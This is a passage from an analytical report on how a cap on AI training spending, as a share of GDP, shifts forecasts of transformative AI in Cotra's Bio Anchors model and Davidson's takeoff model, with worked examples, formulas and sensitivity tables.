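These dates come from the formula and a sharp cap, not from Cotra's spreadsheet, in which spending seems to slow gradually. With the gradual cap used earlier for illustration, a developer would meet the 2050 requirement about six weeks later. The delay is longest, about ten months, for a requirement that the developer could afford under the sharp cap just as it starts to limit spending.

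Lowering the cap to the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP makes the forecast date 1.4 years later. Basing the cap on gross world product instead of US GDP makes the date 2.1 years earlier, much less than the four years spending takes to grow from one cap to the other. Any cap above about 5 percent of US GDP gives the same date as no cap, because spending on its current trend has only reached that level by the time the developer can afford the training requirement.

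The same inputs give a date for each of Cotra's biological estimates. Each date in the table uses the median of the estimate as if it were the exact requirement, and the requirement falls from 2025 onwards, as in her spreadsheet.

| Requirement (FLOP) | 0.1% cap | 1% cap | 10% cap | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ (brain lifetime) | 2028.3 | 2028.3 | 2028.3 | 2028.3 |
| 10³² (short horizon) | 2039.1 | 2037.8 | 2037.8 | 2037.8 |
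| 10³³ (genome) | 2042.7 | 2040.2 | 2040.2 | 2040.2 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ (medium horizon) | 2047.9 | 2044.3 | 2043.7 | 2043.7 |
| 10³⁷ (long horizon) | 2056.8 | 2053.2 | 2049.7 | 2049.7 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 2070.9 | 2067.3 | 2063.8 | 2059.2 |

Removing a 1 percent cap moves the medium-horizon estimate eight months earlier and the evolution estimate eight years earlier. Raising the cap tenfold moves the date the full 3.5 years earlier only in the last two rows. With a 10 percent cap, the evolution estimate is still 4.6 years later than with no cap, but by then a developer following the trend would be spending more than the whole of US GDP on one run.

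Davidson's published comparison with Bio Anchors offers a rough check on this arithmetic. In it, Cotra's model gives 2043 for a requirement of about 10³³ FLOP, 2050 for 10³⁶ and 2062 for 10³⁹. The formula gives 2040, 2050 and 2060. Part of the gap at the low end probably comes from the pace of algorithmic progress. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Cotra's halving time was 3 years for the short-horizon estimate and 2 years for the medium and long ones. A 3-year halving time moves the formula's first date to 2042.

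### The same requirement at present growth rates

At the recent pace of about threefold a year, algorithmic progress raises r from 0.9 to nearly 2 doublings a year. With the other inputs unchanged, the developer can afford the 2050 requirement in 2037, five years before a 1 percent cap would bind. Any cap above 0.23 percent of GDP then gives the same date, and a cap of 0.1 percent delays the date by only seven months.

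For a compute requirement met far in the future, a tenfold higher cap now saves at most 1.6 years (3.32 doublings ÷ 2.03 doublings a year). If the price-performance of chips also improves 49 percent a year, the saving falls to 1.5 years. Hardly any forecast would show the full saving, because spending that doubles every two years doesn't reach a cap of 10 percent of GDP until 2049. By then the developer could afford a requirement of 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's evolution estimate.

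Whitfill and colleagues estimated the pace of algorithmic progress from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. They got about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. With chips improving 49 percent a year, a tenfold change in the cap moves the forecast date by at most 2.1 years at the bottom of that interval and at most seven months at the top.

Spending is also growing faster than Cotra assumed. If the largest training run cost $400 million in mid-2026 and that figure keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, it will reach 1 percent of US GDP in mid-2034. By then effective compute would be about 150 million times its 2026 level, so the cap would change a forecast only if the forecaster thinks transformative AI needs more than that. The hardware for such a run would cost trillions of dollars, and a shortage of chips or power could well stop the trend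 before then.

### When algorithmic progress depends on experiments

The formula assumes that algorithms improve at a fixed pace regardless of how much developers spend. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the pace depends on how fast computation for experiments grows, so a cap that limits experiments as well as the final training run also slows algorithmic progress.

Let e be the number of doublings in algorithmic efficiency that each doubling of experimental computation eventually produces, and h the doublings per year from cheaper chips. A cap k times higher then gives (1 + e) × log₂(k) extra doublings of effective compute, while effective compute under a binding cap grows by (1 + e) × (h + g) a year. The factor 1 + e cancels, which leaves

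shift = log₂(k) ÷ (h + g)

Algorithmic progress drops out of the denominator because it now slows down for the developer with the lower cap too, and so no longer helps that developer catch up. A tenfold change in the cap now moves the forecast date by 7.5 years at Cotra's rate of chip improvement and by 5.4 years at the recent rate of 49 percent a year.

The table applies both versions to a requirement ten billion times the effective compute of the largest run in mid-2026, again with spending growing 2.4-fold a year. In both versions, algorithms improve threefold a year until spending reaches the cap.

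| Cap, share of US GDP | Year it binds | Date if algorithms keep improving threefold a year | Date if algorithmic progress slows with experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 2036.2 | 2036.2 |
| 1% | 2034.4 | 2037.2 | 2039.7 |
| 0.1% | 2031.7 | 2038.7 | 2045.1 |
| 0.01% | 2029.0 | 2040.2 | 2050.5 |

The last column probably overstates the effect. It assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as the cap binds, but in the model it takes some time to reach the slower rate. The column also leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues add them in an appendix, using estimates that labour accounts for about two-thirds of the input to OpenAI's algorithmic research and that its staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. With those estimates, a tenfold change in the cap moves the forecast date by about 3.5 years instead of 5.4. However, no company can expand its staff by 60 percent a year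 for decades. If hiring slowed, the shift would grow again unless AI systems took over the research.

A cap on the final run need not limit experiments, so which of the last two columns applies depends on the reason for the cap. The fourth column fits if investors limit the money available, since a shortage affects everything a developer buys. If the cap reflects caution about spending too much on one run, which is closer to how Cotra described her cap, the third column fits better.

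### When the cap binds within a few years

A low cap affects even fairly near forecasts. If investors refused to finance any run costing more than 0.01 percent of US GDP, about $3 billion, spending would reach the cap around the end of 2028 on the present trend. The forecast date for reaching a million times the effective compute of 2026 would then move from 2032 to 2034, or to 2039 if experiments also slowed. A cap of 1 percent would not change that forecast.

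Spending can also jump to its limit instead of climbing there. The American national project that Epoch AI considered would have made the largest training run about 500 times bigger by the end of 2027. Spending would then be at the limit from the start, so changing the limit would have its full effect on the forecast date for any requirement beyond the first big run. The effect is still modest. NASA's peak share of GDP was twice the Manhattan Project's, and changing the limit by a factor of two moves the date by five months at present growth rates, or by about 19 months if algorithmic progress depends on experiments.

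### Published sensitivity tests

Davidson's median date for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks is 2043, ten years earlier than the Bio Anchors median he compares it with, although both use the same distribution of compute requirements. He attributes about six years of the difference to AI systems that speed up research and economic growth before they can do everything, and two to faster-growing spending. Other changes in his model narrow or widen the gap, so these two effects don't add up to ten years.

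The two years match the 2.1 years that the formula gives for raising the cap from 1 percent of US GDP to 1 percent of GWP, but this is partly luck, because the largest run in his simulations seldom reaches his ceiling. His forecast is earlier mostly because he lets spending grow about 25 percent a year after the point where growth in Cotra's model slows to 3 percent.

He also tested which parameters most affect takeoff speed, the time AI takes to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He moved each parameter from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The compute requirement mattered most, followed by the gap in effective compute between those two levels of ability. Five more inputs came next, including how much harder research becomes when more people do it at once and how far extra computation at the time of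 use can replace training. Neither of his two spending ceilings was among these seven inputs. The ranking doesn't show how much the ceilings affect the date of arrival, because a cap that delayed both milestones equally would move that date but leave takeoff speed unchanged.

A simpler calculation in Davidson's report isolates the ceiling on the largest training run's share of the world's chips. Leaving out automation by AI, he estimates that effective compute grows about fivefold a year after wake-up while that share is rising, then about 2.5-fold a year once the share reaches its limit. At the slower rate, tenfold growth takes 2.5 years, so lowering the limit from 10 percent of the world's computation to 1 percent would delay a developer by about 2.5 years. Automation makes effective compute grow roughly 2.5 times as fast, which would cut the delay to about one year.

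AI that accelerates research makes the cap less important in a further way. The *Takeoff speeds report* finds that automation begins to matter for progress in hardware and software when AI has taken over about a quarter of cognitive tasks, but matters for spending only at about 45 percent. In terms of the formula, r rises before g does. Davidson's median simulation figures show how far r can rise:

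| Time before AI can do all cognitive tasks | Price-performance of chips doubles every | Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | Time to make up a tenfold lower cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | about 4.7 years |
| 5 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | about 4 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | about 2 years |
| 1 year | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | about 5 months |

The last column applies the formula to his rates, with 3 percent economic growth. It's a rough guide, because his medians for hardware and software don't come from the same simulation. The five-month figure also applies only if the cap starts to bind in the final year. If it starts to bind ten years out, the developer falls behind while progress is slow, reaches the fast period later, and keeps most of the original delay.

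When Crox updated the model, he varied a related parameter, the growth rate of world semiconductor spending after wake-up. Raising it from 19 to 40 percent a year brought takeoff forward by about four months in his central scenario. His other changes together moved the date by more than a decade.

Whitfill and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to a binding cap. They asked how METR's time horizon would change if computation grew more slowly. METR evaluates AI models, and the time horizon is the length of a software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months.

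For future computation they used OpenAI's own projections of its spending to 2030, as the news site The Information reported them, and assumed that growth continued afterwards at the 2029 to 2030 rate. On this path OpenAI's computation grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and then slows. The paper compares the result with a continuation of the old trend:

| Milestone | Effect of the slowdown |
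|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50 percent reliability | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks, 80 percent reliability | 7 years later |
| One-week tasks, 50 percent reliability | 2 years later |
| One-week tasks, 50 percent reliability, with diminishing returns to computation | 7 years later |

These delays are longer than most of those in the worked examples, mainly because algorithmic progress in this model slows along with growth in computation. The last row is a robustness check. The authors saw some sign in their data that each further increase in training computation lengthens the horizon by less, and allowing for this more than tripled the delay.

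A cap that held back all of a developer's research computation would slow progress much more sharply than in OpenAI's projection. With spending growing 2.4-fold a year and chips improving 49 percent, computation grows about 3.6-fold a year. Under a binding cap it grows 1.5-fold, so it doubles a third as often. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen in proportion, from 7 months to about 21. Their web tool lets readers enter any path of spending or computation.

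The delay would be much shorter if AI systems could replace researchers and improve algorithms without many more experiments, which the model rules out.

### Which inputs matter most

The easiest way to compare the inputs is to change them one at a time in the worked example, where the starting date is 2050. The ranges are judgement calls, but each includes values that forecasters have seriously used.

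| Input | Range | Dates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement | a thousand times lower or higher | 2040–2061 | 20 years |
| Algorithmic progress | threefold a year, or doubling every 3 years | 2038–2055 | 18 years |
| Price-performance of chips | 49% a year, or doubling every 4 years | 2046–2055 | 9 years |
| Growth of spending | doubling every year, or every 8.4 years | 2050–2056 | 6 years |
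| Spending cap | 10%, or 0.1%, of US GDP | 2047–2054 | 6 years |

Forecast dates vary more with the training compute requirement than with the cap because forecasters disagree more about the requirement. Once the cap binds, making the requirement ten times lower moves the date as much as making the cap ten times higher, since both close the gap by the same factor. But Cotra's biological estimates of the requirement span 13 orders of magnitude, while a reasonable range for the cap spans about two.

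Davidson's model gives a similar result. When he lowered the median requirement by five orders of magnitude, from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034, or about two years for each factor of ten. A tenfold change in a binding cap should move the date by about as much, though the comparison isn't exact because a lower requirement also shortens the distance between partial and full automation.

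An error in the cap is a single factor that the developer makes up once, while an error in the yearly rate of algorithmic progress grows every year until the forecast date. Astral Codex Ten argues that correcting this rate alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. The same article finds that the choice among biological anchors mattered much less, because the high and low ones roughly cancel and using only the most plausible one gives almost the same estimate. In the worked example, changing algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by 12 years, while removing the cap brings it forward by 2.5. Davidson estimated that a more aggressive assumption about software would shorten his own timelines by 2 to 5 years. That effect is smaller, perhaps because his faster case had doubling times of one to two years, still slower than the threefold yearly gains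 measured since.

The growth rate of spending affects the forecast date only if spending is still below the cap when the developer can afford the requirement. In the example, spending that doubles every year reaches the cap in 2033 instead of 2042, but the date is still 2050. With the 8.4-year doubling time from the 2022 tournament, spending is only about 0.02 percent of GDP when the developer can afford the requirement, so none of the caps in the table affects the date, which moves to 2056.

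Hadshar found a far larger effect with the tournament's inputs, partly because those inputs also started from a much lower cost and partly because Cotra's spreadsheet limits total algorithmic improvement. When algorithms stop improving, r falls, and each lost doubling of spending takes longer to recover.

### The later part of the distribution

The same limits explain why the cap matters most in the last decades of a long forecast. Cotra's spreadsheet sets a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, it reaches that limit around 2078. After that, how far a tenfold higher cap moves the forecast date depends on which other inputs are still improving.

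| Still improving | Most that a tenfold higher cap can save |
|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 3.5 years |
| Algorithms only | 6.1 years |
| Chips only | 7.5 years |
| Neither | 78 years |

In the last case, only economic growth raises the amount of computation a developer can afford, and an economy growing 3 percent a year takes 78 years to grow tenfold. If transformative AI requires a very large amount of computation, the cap can therefore determine whether it arrives this century.

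Davidson's 10,000 simulations, which Epoch AI coded and ran, show that changing an input moves some parts of a distribution more than others. Davidson drew each parameter from a range and tested two distributions for the compute requirement.

| Percentile | Median requirement about 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 20th | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
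| 50th | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |

The 10th percentile moves by less than three years and the 80th by 26. The late percentiles come largely from simulations with high requirements and slow progress, where each factor of ten takes a long time to cover. Changing the cap by a factor of ten should have a similar effect, but move early dates even less, because a cap has no influence before it binds. The simulations can't isolate the cap's effect because Davidson made the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment rise and fall together.

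A tenfold change in the cap would change the probability of transformative AI by 2050 by about 5 percentage points and the probability by 2100 by 2 or 3, even though it moves the late percentiles of the forecast by more years. Between 2030 and 2050, the probability in Cotra's forecast rises from 8 to 47 percent while effective compute in the worked example grows by about seven orders of magnitude, so each factor of ten adds roughly 5 points. Between 2050 and 2100, the probability rises by 31 points over about 14 orders of magnitude, so each factor of ten adds about 2 points, or somewhat more if progress slows as it nears the limits in her forecast.

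Changing the cap makes no difference for 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median of current opinion. No change to the cap would have raised that probability.

The article also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as the price of computation and algorithmic efficiency. The cap is another single value, but replacing it with a range would widen the forecast only slightly. If caps of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent were equally likely, the date in the worked example would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 years. If the other inputs already gave a standard deviation of 20 years, adding independent uncertainty about the cap would raise it to 20.2. A range for algorithmic progress would widen the forecast far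 more and put more probability on early dates.
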